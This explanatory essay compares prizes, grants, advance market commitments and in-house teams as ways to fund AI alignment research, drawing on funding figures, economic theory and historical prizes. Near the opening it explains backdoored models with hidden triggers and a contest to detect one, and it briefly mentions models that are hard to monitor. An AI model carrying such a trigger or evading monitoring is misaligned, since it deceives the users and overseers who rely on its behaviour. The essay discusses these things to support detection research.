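# Inducement prizes and in-house teams as ways to fund AI alignment research

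## What are the ways to pay for alignment research, and who pays now?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as people intend and on detecting when they do not. A funder can hire researchers, give grants to outsiders, or offer a prize to whoever solves a stated problem.

Alignment research is needed because of how developers build AI. To build a language model, engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well and scores well on practice tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They then test the model, but even if it does well, it may behave differently in situations nobody tried.

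A hidden trigger is a simple example. A model can answer every ordinary question properly but behave differently when a particular phrase appears in its input. A tester who does not know the phrase could run thousands of checks and find nothing wrong. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* describes a contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel planted such a trigger in a model that anyone could download, and offered $50,000 in prizes for working out what it was. They knew there was a trigger to find because they had planted it, whereas a company checking its own newest model does not know whether there is anything to find.

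In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Managers decide whether to hold a model back, but they can only do so if researchers can notice a problem, which may be getting harder. In September 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, described concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more difficult to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

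### Four arrangements

An in-house team consists of salaried alignment researchers at a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A grant is money that a funder pays before the work is done, based on a proposal and regardless of the result. An inducement prize is money that a funder promises to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a set quantity of a product that meets a specification, once someone makes it.

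Economists call salaries and grants push funding, because they pay for effort, and prizes and advance market commitments (AMCs) pull funding, because they pay for results. The four arrangements differ in who bears the loss if the research fails, who chooses the approach, and when the funder pays.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost of failure | Who chooses the method | When money changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
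| In-house team | The company | The company's managers and researchers | Continuously, while the work goes on |
| Grant | The funder | The applicant proposes a method, and the funder picks among proposals | Before the work, or in instalments during it |
| Inducement prize | The contestants, who finance their own attempts | Each contestant | In a lump sum, after a judge accepts a solution |
| AMC | The developer, until a product qualifies | The developer | Unit by unit, as buyers take delivery |

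The column on method matters because each method requires the funder to know different things. A grantmaker has to decide who is best placed to reach a goal. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, points out that the funder of an inducement prize doesn't have to decide this or have a view on how to reach the goal. But the prize funder does have to describe the goal well enough that strangers can work toward it.

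The distinction between a prize and an AMC is not sharp, but Kudymowa and colleagues offer two rough differences. An AMC usually pays per unit, while a prize pays once, and an AMC is meant to encourage production rather than invention. For the hidden-trigger problem, a prize might pay for the first method that reliably finds planted triggers, while an AMC might pay for each of the first thousand model inspections a supplier carries out with such a method.

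Recognition prizes, such as the Nobel, reward past work that nobody specified in advance. They therefore cannot direct researchers to a particular problem as inducement prizes can, but they may make a field more attractive.

### In-house teams

Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on alignment, and the available headcounts differ widely. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. On those figures, the three companies employ about one in seven of the total, and the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50, employs more than any one of them.

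These figures are guesses. The post lists organisations found with an AI search tool and estimates their staff from their websites, and Apart Research appears twice with different numbers. The author agreed with a commenter that the method misses many academics who do the same work under another name, because it counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations.

A newspaper column from six months later, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gives a much larger figure for the companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI alone, against the 15 in the forum post. The larger figure probably includes people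 who test products for abuse, moderate content or write policy, and the smaller one probably leaves out many researchers. Hiring cannot plausibly explain a gap that size. Olson's column does not define a safety role, so it is unclear how many of the 373 do alignment research.

Support for alignment research can also be measured in computing power, since alignment experiments on large models need a lot of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing among kinds of work. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research and development computing between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is one company's own estimate for one week, and "safety" is again broader than alignment.

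Most senior machine-learning researchers at AI companies earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, according to the newsletter The Counterfactual. As a crude estimate, paying researchers at that rate would cost at least $40 million a year for the 85 people in the lower count and up to about $370 million for the 373 in the higher count, excluding computing costs.

### Grants

Philanthropic grants are better documented. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on November 1, lists the main funders. Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected total of about $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, but Manifund does not think this changes the overall picture much.

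| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | A plan that covers catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A ceiling for all its causes, which include animal welfare |
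| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Its own goal for the year's end |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | The fund's published total |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | A mixture of estimates and published totals |

The first three rows make up more than three quarters of the 2026 total, and all three figures are uncertain. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half the total. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

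Much of this money also goes to things other than alignment research, such as policy work, security and training programmes. Manifund reports that Coefficient committed a total of $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025. Of that, $140 million went through its technical safety team, according to The Counterfactual. This is probably the closest available figure for the largest funder's spending on alignment research, though it also includes related subjects.

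Government money is harder to add up. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Britain's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million to which companies and philanthropists also contribute. Companies also support outside research in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed to provide, over five years, computing that it valued at $250 million for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

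Estimates for the whole field are even less precise. In the 2025 talk *How to spend 100x more on safety*, Manifund's head put safety spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI as a whole. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* gives an estimate of $1–2 billion a year for the United States alone. Safety spending is defined so loosely that both estimates could be right.

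### Prizes and AMCs

The sums offered as prizes are tiny by comparison. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on keeping AI systems open to correction and shutdown by people. Manifund reports that by the end of September 2026 the fund had awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work, which makes them recognition prizes. Together with the $50,000 hidden-trigger contest, that comes to $125,000, less than a thousandth of what Coefficient's technical team gave out in 2025. Past alignment contests would add to the total, but prizes have been a minor source of funding in this field.

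The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has announced a much larger prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections in which frontier AI companies would check one another for security risks before releasing a model. The prize is not for alignment research, but its design is a useful example. Only Tallinn's first $5 million is firm. Another $5 million depends on other funders putting in two dollars for each of his. The fund will also consider grants to people preparing an inspection, which would combine upfront funding with a prize and help those who could not afford to work for years on the chance of winning.

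Nobody appears to have set up an advance market commitment (AMC) for alignment. For a related purpose, Delaney suggests a commitment to buy a set number of devices that would let a data centre run finished AI models but not train new ones. Such a device would help governments check that companies keep an agreement, but it would not make a model behave as intended.

### New donors

How to pay for alignment research has become a pressing question because much more money is coming. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds $180 billion in OpenAI shares, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to The Counterfactual. Ordinary employees hold shares too. When Anthropic filed to go public, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that a listing could let some of them sell, and the Associated Press reported the listing in November 2026. A few months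 earlier, Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that he expected many of these employees to become rich donors who care deeply about AI safety and to find few organisations ready to take their money. He was writing about political giving, but research has a similar bottleneck.

Making grants takes time and judgement, and few people do it. The Counterfactual estimates that AI safety has 30 to 60 grantmakers, and Coefficient gave out its $140 million with three investigators. If the 2026 forecasts are right, each grantmaker in the field will have to give out about $30–60 million this year.

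Pull funding looks attractive because a prize funder does not have to pick the researchers in advance. Delaney adds reasons particular to these donors. Their shares may rise quickly in value, so a dollar they promise now and pay later could cost them less than half as much as a dollar they grant today. By then, better AI may also help with the judging. And researchers who would hesitate to take money directly from AI company staff might accept it from a prize with clear criteria and independent judges.

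The argument about growth only works if the funder expects higher returns than the contestants do, as a commenter on Delaney's post pointed out. If everyone can double their money in a year, a contestant will value £2 million next year no more than £1 million now, so the funder gains nothing by waiting. A prize moves the work of evaluation from before the research to after it, which saves labour only where checking a solution is easier than choosing a researcher.

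Delaney raises the idea of a grand prize of "perhaps billions" of dollars for solving alignment, and The Counterfactual calls for "billion-dollar moonshot prizes", but neither makes this the main recommendation. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution in enough detail, expects progress to come in many small steps, and concludes that one big prize at the end is not the best approach. The Counterfactual argues that a field of a few thousand people cannot absorb billions in research funding. It would spend the first billions on mass media and politics and fund prizes with whatever remains.

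Grants may also scale better than the bottleneck suggests, if funders make them larger. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues for spending $1–50 billion a year across the field within two or three years, much of it to have AI systems do safety research. Coefficient has already begun to make larger grants. Manifund lists a single Coefficient grant of $160 million, announced in July 2026, and a Coefficient programme for new organisations that offers $20 million to $200 million or more to those ready to expand. Larger grants let one investigator place more money, but more is lost when the choice is wrong.

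The source of the new money makes it harder to separate company funding from outside funding, because a donor whose fortune consists of AI company shares has a stake in how those companies fare, even after leaving their jobs there. Some funders already guard against this. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient says that by default it donates its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its policy funding free of any financial interest in them.

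### Four tests

Whether an outside prize would do better than a company's own team depends largely on four conditions.

- Specification: the funder can state exactly, before anyone starts work, what would count as success.
- Verification: a judge can find out whether a submitted solution does what the funder asked for.
- Independence: the people who do the research and judge it are free of commercial pressure to reach a convenient answer.
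- Kept promises: the money or computing power arrives when it falls due, even if that is years later and the donor's shares have lost most of their value.

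## When does economic theory favour a prize over paying researchers directly?

Whether theory favours a prize depends mostly on what the funder and the researchers each know before the work starts. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts as ways for a government to get something invented. A patent gives the inventor the sole right to sell the invention for a fixed number of years. A research contract pays for the work directly, which is roughly what grantmakers and employers do.

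A patent keeps competitors out, which lets the inventor charge more than the product costs to make. Some people who would have gained from the product then go without it, and economists call this lost benefit deadweight loss. Prizes and contracts avoid it, but a government has to fund them through taxes, which also do some economic damage.

Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, highlights two of Wright's results. Prizes and contracts beat patents if the government and researchers both know a project's costs and benefits, and monopoly prices would do more damage than taxes. Patents may be better if researchers know more than the government, and the government has to set its terms before it can learn what they know. With a patent, an inventor who expects few buyers will drop a poor project without an official having to identify it.

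Shavell and van Ypersele (1998), in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, consider a case where a single inventor knows how much people want the product but the government knows only the range of possibilities. The government's best option is a reward equal to the average value, so the inventor invests too little in an unusually valuable idea and too much in a weak one. Patent profits rise with the value of the idea but are always smaller than its full benefit to society, so neither system is better in general.

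Patents are not much use for alignment, which leaves prizes and direct payment. A funder wants every developer to adopt a good method, and many of the people who would benefit from safer models would never buy the method. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, make the same point about military equipment and pure science, where inventors cannot collect most of the value they create.

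A prize works best when the funder knows what a solution is worth and the researchers know what it would cost. *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002) gives the example of an army buying weapons, which can set a sensible reward because it defines their value itself. Challenge Works, an organisation that runs prizes, says in its guide *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) that the funder does not have to estimate the cost. *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) uses a formal model and finds that prizes suit a buyer who can specify a need but does not know which technology would meet it.

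Maurer and Scotchmer point out that Wright also assumes all the researchers have the same idea. They distinguish between needs that everyone recognises and ideas that only one person has had. A funder can post a prize for finding hidden triggers in models, because people already know they want this, but it cannot easily post one for discovering a kind of failure it has not thought of. A researcher who suspects such a failure needs a grantmaker willing to consider the idea, or a salaried job with time to investigate it.

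### A worked example

Suppose each attempt at an alignment problem costs $1 million. Half of the outside teams have a 20% chance of success and the other half have none, and only the teams know which kind they are. Teams succeed or fail independently. The funder promises a prize, V, and awards it to one team at random if several succeed.

The hopeless teams stay out. Capable teams keep entering as long as they expect to win back their costs. If each has a chance p of success and n of them enter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Each team can expect an equal share of the average payout, so n teams enter as long as

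V × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ n ≥ $1 million.

Maurer and Scotchmer use the same rule for patent races: firms enter until the expected revenue per firm falls to the cost of taking part. With a $10 million prize, each team can expect to win $1.04 million on average if eight teams enter and $0.96 million if nine do, so eight enter.

| Prize | Capable teams that enter | Chance of a solution | Average payout |
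|---|---|---|---|
| $5M | 1 | 20% | $1.0M |
| $7M | 4 | 59% | $4.1M |
| $10M | 8 | 83% | $8.3M |
| $20M | 19 | 99% | $19.7M |

A prize must be large enough to compensate entrants for the risk of failing, or nobody will enter. Maurer and Scotchmer give the example of drug development, where the industry estimates that fewer than one effort in five succeeds. A reward paid only for success must therefore be at least five times the average cost of an effort.

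Now suppose the funder gives grants instead and cannot tell the two kinds of team apart. It needs about 16 grants, costing $16 million, to reach eight capable teams. (The chance of a solution is then 81%, since an unlucky draw may contain fewer than eight capable teams. A seventeenth grant brings it back to 83%.) The prize costs about half as much because each team knows which kind it is and uses that knowledge to decide whether to enter.

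That saving shrinks if the grantmaker can tell which teams are capable. A grantmaker who picks a capable team three times out of four needs to make 11 grants, and one who is always right needs eight, which costs slightly less than the prize.

The saving also disappears if the grantmaker has time to fund the teams one by one. Suppose it still cannot tell the teams apart, but waits for each result before giving the next grant, and stops at the first success or after 17 failures. It will spend $8.3 million on average for an 83% chance of success, the same as with the prize. In this example, a prize is better than blind grants only if the funder is in a hurry. Alignment funders may well be, because a method that arrives after 17 rounds of grants could be too late to use.

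Maurer and Scotchmer give a broader version of this argument, in which the funder learns from partial results and moves money between approaches. Their example is nuclear fusion. After the tokamak, a Soviet design, did well in trials in the 1960s, funders elsewhere shifted towards it, and by 1972 laboratories outside the Soviet Union had built or begun at least 17. Rivals racing for a patent or a prize might have kept the early results to themselves. Even with the results shared, no approach had met its goals when Maurer and Scotchmer wrote some three decades later.

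The example also assumes that the judge is never fooled. The prize depends heavily on this, since hopeless teams stay out only because they expect to lose. If a judge passed more than one in ten worthless entries, a hopeless team with no rivals would expect to make money from a $10 million prize. The funder would then attract the teams it wanted to avoid and pay to examine their entries.

### Too many entrants, or too few

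When eight teams work on one problem, each might succeed where the others fail. The eighth team raises the chance of a solution by about four percentage points. If a solution is worth $10 million to society, that increase does not justify the team's $1 million cost, and the best number of teams is four. If a solution is worth $50 million, the best number is 11. A $10 million prize draws eight teams in both cases, which is too many in the first and too few in the second.

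Maurer and Scotchmer show that this mismatch is general. A team decides whether to enter based on its expected share of the reward, but its value to society depends on how much it adds to the overall chance of success. Free entry can therefore bring in too many teams or too few, and it can also bring in the wrong ones. In another of their examples, two firms could win a $100 prize, one at a cost of $60 and the other at $70. If both enter, each expects to win $50, which is less than its cost, so only one will enter, and it may be the more expensive one.

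A funder can limit entry to a contest to keep contestants' effort up. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, studied research tournaments, in which the funder promises a fixed prize for the best entry. Tournaments help when no court could check whether an invention met a standard, because the funder has to pay someone and so gains nothing by pretending that the entries are poor. But Taylor found that each contestant makes less effort as the number of contestants grows, so open entry is not the best policy.

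Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, found that two is the best number of contestants in a large class of contests. A single contestant would win without trying, so the funder needs a second. Each further contestant adds start-up costs and makes everyone else less likely to win. With so few places, it matters who gets them. Ordinary auctions generally fail to select the best-qualified contestants, so Fullerton and McAfee propose an entry auction that does.

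Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, also conclude that the funder should invite two suppliers to innovate. In their design, each supplier names the prize it wants. If one supplier is stronger, the funder should handicap it to keep the contest close.

Maurer and Scotchmer work through a simplified version in which both firms are sure to succeed if they try. Suppose the invention is worth $10 million to the funder and costs either firm $1 million to develop. Each firm commits in advance to a price, and the funder later buys the better offer. The other firm could undercut a predictable price, so each firm picks its price at random and stays out altogether 10% of the time. Neither firm takes part 1% of the time, which leaves the funder with nothing. The funder pays $1.8 million on average, but 81% of the time both firms do the work and only one is paid. Fixing the prices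 early also protects the firms from the hold-up problem, in which a buyer can push the price down once the seller has already paid for development.

The advice to invite two contestants does not apply easily to alignment. Limiting entry makes sense when people broadly know how to solve a problem and the result depends on how hard they work, because the funder can then get more out of each contestant by giving it a reason to try harder. When nobody knows which approach will succeed, the funder needs more approaches, and some of the apparent duplication is worth paying for. In the worked example, where each team has one approach and one chance, two capable teams would give only a 36% chance of a solution.

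### Teams that cannot afford to lose

In the worked example, each of the eight teams has about a 10% chance of winning the prize and a 90% chance of losing $1 million. Few academic groups would probably accept those odds, even if they are fair on average. Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that people who dislike risk, or who have little money, will invest too little in uncertain research.

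Suppose teams enter only if they expect to win at least $2 for each $1 they stake. The $10 million prize now draws one team instead of eight, and the chance of a solution falls from 83% to 20%. To attract eight teams again, the funder has to offer $19.2 million. The average payout is then $16 million, the same as the cost of the blind grants.

A prize also works less well when capable teams lack cash. If only four of the eight capable teams can raise $1 million, the chance of a solution is 59%, and a larger prize doesn't help the other four unless someone will lend to them against their chance of winning. Investors might, but they would have to judge the teams, which the prize was meant to spare the funder from doing.

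The funder can take on the risk by paying costs as they arise. Arrow describes how the military does this with suppliers, which lets it choose firms for their skill rather than their ability to survive a loss. The drawback, as with fire insurance, is that people covered against failure have less reason to prevent it. Brennan and colleagues think the buyer should still bear more of the risk as research gets riskier, by paying in advance or committing to a payment.

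In the model in *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke and Chen, 2019), the choice between a prize and a grant depends on what the funder can observe about the researcher. The funder deals with one researcher and can always see how much she invests. If the funder knows her ability but cannot see her effort, the best arrangement is a prize with an entry fee. If it can see her effort but not her ability, the best arrangement is a grant with no prize.

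The second result differs from the worked example, where hidden ability was the whole reason for using a prize, partly because the grants are different. The grants in the worked example cover the full cost, so hopeless teams lose nothing by applying. Rietzke and Chen's grant covers only part of the cost, and the researcher also earns a private return if she succeeds, so a researcher who expects to fail has a reason not to exaggerate her ability. Prizes are expensive in their model because able researchers are more likely to win them, so a prize large enough to motivate a weaker researcher overpays a stronger one. When both ability and effort are hidden, the most able researchers should always get a prize, while a grant alone may be best for the less able.

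A partial grant would also work well in the example. Suppose the funder offers $900,000 in advance and a $500,000 bonus to every team that succeeds. A capable team breaks even, since a 20% chance of the bonus is worth the $100,000 of its costs that the advance doesn't cover. A hopeless team would lose $100,000, so it does not apply. The funder can support eight capable teams for $8 million on average, slightly less than the prize costs, and each team risks a tenth as much as it would under the prize. Gallini and Scotchmer report a similar result for cases with several firms, where the best scheme combines fixed payments with prizes.

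The catch is that teams must really spend the money on the attempt. A hopeless team that spent $500,000 and quietly kept the rest would be delighted to apply. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that what keeps grantees honest is the prospect of further grants. Call the cost of a project c, the grant G, the number of fundable ideas a researcher has each year λ, and the yearly discount rate r. The researcher does the work if

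c ≤ (λ ÷ r) × (G − c).

The left-hand side is what the researcher saves by doing nothing, and the right-hand side is the value of the future grants she would lose. Someone who has a good idea every two years and discounts the future at 10% a year would need a $1.2 million grant for a $1 million project. Someone who has good ideas less often would need a larger grant. The threat of losing future grants only works if the researcher believes the funder will still be giving them in several years, so a donor making a single large gift cannot use it.

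### The case for a salary

All the arrangements discussed so far pay for a result that somebody can recognise. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), considered workers who divide their time between a task that is easy to measure and one that is not. A large reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the other, so a flat wage can be better than payment by results.

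This problem is severe in alignment research. A prize for the model that misbehaves least on a set of tests rewards contestants for doing well on those tests, but not for looking for misbehaviour that the tests miss. A contestant who finds such misbehaviour has a reason to keep quiet about it. An employer can ask researchers to do both kinds of work and pay them the same salary whatever they find.

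Employers can still use rewards. *Balancing Incentives in Pharmaceutical Research* used detailed records of drug companies' research programmes and found that companies that strongly rewarded basic research with promotion were also more likely to give scientists strong incentives for applied research. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory, in which a strong reward for one task calls for a strong reward for the other. Drug companies eventually find out whether a drug works, but an alignment team's managers may have less evidence when they decide whom to promote.

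Holmström pointed out in *Agency Costs and Innovation* (1989) that large companies doing mostly routine work tend to develop rules and measurements suited to that work, which makes their researchers harder to manage well. An alignment team at a company rushing to ship products could easily have this problem, even if salaries are the right way to pay its members.

Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models a worker who can use a familiar method or try a new one that will probably fail at first but may turn out better. If pay depends on early results, the worker sticks with the familiar method. The best contract for encouraging experiments tolerates early failure, sometimes even rewards it, and pays well for later success. A prize with a distant deadline rewards later success but provides no income in the meantime. A secure job provides that income, but the researcher may gain little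 from eventual success unless the employer adds a bonus or shares.

In *The Management of Innovation* (1994), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole describe a research unit and a customer who both contribute to an invention that they cannot specify in advance. Whoever owns the invention has more reason to contribute, so the researchers should own it if their effort matters more, and the customer should own it if its money and equipment matter more. Researchers with no cash may be unable to buy ownership from the customer, even when they should have it. In alignment research, the customer is a company with a frontier model and the computers to run it. The more a project depends on these, the stronger the argument for doing it in-house.

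The inventor may also not be the best person to put the invention to use. Che, Iossa and Rey (2017), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, find that a buyer who cannot observe research effort or implementation costs should use both a cash prize and a contract to carry out the project. The buyer should favour the inventor in the competition for that contract only if the idea is valuable enough. An outside team that won an alignment prize would usually need a company to build its method into a model, so such a contract may be of little use to the team.

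Suppose, in the worked example, that access to a model raises a team's chance of success from 20% to 40%. Four in-house attempts would then give a company an 87% chance of a solution for $4 million, compared with an 83% chance for $8.3 million with the prize. A large company with many projects can also absorb the failures, and Arrow describes such a company as its own insurer.

The lower cost, however, comes from the access, not the salaries. If the company gave outside contestants the same access, a $4.6 million prize would draw four capable teams, with the same 87% chance of success and an average payout of $4 million. But a company might not be willing to give outsiders that access, or able to do so safely.

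The in-house figure also assumes that the four attempts are independent, which is doubtful because colleagues share managers, tools and beliefs about what will work. If there is a 50% chance that all the attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of a solution falls from 87% to 64%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 70%. If the chance that they succeed or fail together is more than about 28%, a company cannot match the prize's 83% however much it spends.

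Outside teams may think alike too, especially if they read the same papers and experiment on the same public models. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, a $10 million prize draws only two teams and has a 20% chance of producing a solution. Outsiders are most useful when their mistakes differ from the company's. If the company's own attempts would all succeed or fail together, spending $1 million gives it a 40% chance of success, and spending a second million doesn't improve that chance. Adding the original $10 million prize, with eight independent outside teams, would raise the overall chance to 90%.

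## What have prizes achieved in other fields?

In theory, a prize attracts teams that expect to succeed and saves the funder from picking them. It is hard to tell whether real prizes have done this. Williams points out that judging a prize's effect requires estimating what inventors would have done without it, and most accounts of famous prizes don't include such an estimate. Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found only one study, on English farm machinery, that credibly measured the effect of inducement prizes on the amount of invention.

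### Farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year from 1839 to 1939 and gave prizes for better machines. It announced the prizes a year ahead. Its engineers tested the entries by measuring how hard horses had to pull each plough and trying out reapers on a working farm at harvest. In 1877 the Society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn, but the judges withheld it because none of the entries worked well enough. An improved machine by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won it the next year.

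*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) compares records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions with British patents. Because the Society may have offered prizes for machines that inventors were already improving, the study pays special attention to 1856–1872, when the prizes rotated through three groups of machines in a fixed three-year cycle. A rise in patents for the machines with prizes in those years is more likely to be an effect of the prizes, since the schedule determined which machines had them.

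In the rotation years, each additional medal on offer for a type of machine was associated with about 8% more patents in the year of the show, and a gold medal with 12–16% more. Doubling the cash on offer was associated with less than 1% more. Brunt and colleagues separately counted the patents that inventors later paid £50 to renew, a rough sign of quality. A gold medal was associated with 23% more of these, but the result is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the cash offered alongside it.

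Over the whole century, however, the study found no detectable effect on patents. This is odd, because if the Society favoured fashionable subjects, the estimates outside the rotation years should be too high. Brunt and colleagues suggest that rotation worked better because it gave inventors longer notice. The result could also be chance, since it comes from only 159 observations of ten types of machine. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because inventors patented fewer than one in five entries, and a public contest may have pushed some of them to patent machines they would have built anyway.

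The study found no sign that inventors switched to whichever type of machine had a prize, which could have increased patents for that type without adding to invention overall. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) were more cautious when they published the work as an article under the same title, saying that redirected effort could explain part of the increase. Inventors who never entered the contests also patented more when a gold medal was on offer, perhaps because they learned from the list of prizes which machines farmers wanted.

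The effect on entries is clearer. Over the whole century, each additional medal raised the number of entrants by about 12%, and doubling the cash raised it by 7%. Offering more cash prizes worked better than offering larger ones. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by 23%, while a higher average value did not raise them.

The inventors may still have been motivated by money. The average cash prize was only about a third of the price of one machine, whereas a winner could use the Society's approval to advertise every machine it sold. A medal was valuable because farmers bought machines. Alignment methods have no similar market, though a respected prize might help a researcher get a job or a grant.

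Testing cost far more than the prizes. In 1878 the trials cost an estimated £2,000 a year, while the Society's cash awards averaged about £150 a show over the century (in 1871 prices). The expense was a major reason the Society later held fewer competitions.

### Who solves posted problems

Modern contests provide better data on who enters and who wins. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 scientific problems that 26 companies posted on the website InnoCentive. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. The companies described each problem and the criteria for success in two or three pages, and offered rewards averaging about $30,000. Outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or 29.5%.

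The winners were often working outside their own field. Jeppesen and Lakhani asked contestants to rate on a seven-point scale how far the problem was from their expertise, and each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. One company had been stuck on a problem in chemical engineering until a physicist solved it using electromagnetism. The average effect is small, though, and the estimate relies on contestants' own ratings from a survey that about a third of them completed. Companies may also have preferred unfamiliar solutions because they had already tried the familiar ones.

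Nearly three quarters of winners said that they had based their entry at least partly on an existing solution, their own or someone else's. This suggests that posting a problem is often a way to find a person who already knows most of the answer.

The contests were also cheap for the companies. Each problem attracted about 10 entries, and the contestants surveyed spent an average of 43 hours on theirs. If those averages hold for all the problems, contestants earned an average of roughly $20 an hour, and most earned nothing. About two thirds of the contestants had doctorates. Few people could accept such terms for a year of work, although they may for a week.

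The number of entrants matters too. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested economists' advice to limit entry, using 9,661 programming contests on the website TopCoder. The site divided programmers into groups of up to 20 and gave several groups the same problem. Some people didn't turn up, so the groups differed in size largely by accident.

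Each additional competitor lowered the average score by about five points, from a mean of 283, so rivalry seemed to discourage effort. But the funder of a contest cares about the best entry. Each additional competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points on problems that a standard method could solve, but raised it by about two points on problems that combined several areas of mathematics or computing. This supports open entry where nobody knows which approach will work. However, the contests lasted only 75 minutes and almost all the groups had between 15 and 20 members, so they provide little evidence for choosing between two laboratories and eight.

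### One large prize or several smaller ones

Graff Zivin and Lyons compared two prize structures in an experiment for *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (2020). With the life sciences company Thermo Fisher, they held a weekend contest in Mexico to design software that would help small clinics share medical equipment. They randomly assigned 132 individuals and teams to two groups. In one group, the best entry won $15,000. In the other, the best 10 entries split the same sum, with $6,000 for first place and $600 for each of the last six.

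About a third of each group submitted an entry. Judges who did not know which group an entry came from ranked the entries competing for the single prize almost 25% higher for novelty. These entries also ranked higher for overall quality, but that difference could have been due to chance. Most contestants said they would have preferred several prizes.

The experiment does not show whether a single prize puts people off entering, because the contestants signed up before they knew how the money would be divided. They also gave up no more than a weekend. Hofstetter and colleagues (2017) analysed 260 contests and found, according to Kudymowa and colleagues, that people who won nothing in a winner-takes-all contest made less effort in the next one. A funder that wants the same researchers to keep trying for years may therefore do better to divide the money into several prizes.

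TopCoder also provides some evidence on prestige. Only about a third of its contests offered cash, and its managers told Boudreau and colleagues that they saw little difference in performance between contests with and without it. Competitors cared about their public ratings, which companies such as Google and Facebook used in hiring. Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed six studies of money and prestige and found mixed results, but concluded that funders should put more effort into making a prize prestigious than into making it very large. That is sensible advice when taking part costs little, but prestige does not cover the expense when entrants need a million dollars of computing.

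### Six well-known prizes

No study with a proper comparison group has measured how much invention the largest prizes produced. The cases below still show what each sponsor asked for and how it judged success.

| Prize | Sum | Entrants | What the sponsor measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude reward, 1714 | Up to £20,000 | Open to anyone | Error in a ship's position after a long voyage | Harrison's watch met the standard; he received most of the money after a long dispute |
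| Ansari X Prize, 1996–2004 | $10M | 26 teams | Height, room for three people, and two flights in two weeks | Won in 2004 |
| Google Lunar X Prize, 2007–2018 | $30M in total | About 30 teams | A Moon landing, 500 metres of travel, and video sent back | Main prizes unclaimed |
| DARPA desert races, 2004 and 2005 | $1M, then $2M | 15 vehicles started in 2004 and 23 in 2005 | Time to finish a desert course without a driver | No finisher in 2004; five in 2005 |
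| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | $4M for first place | Seven finalists | Planted software flaws found and repaired | Won in 2025 |
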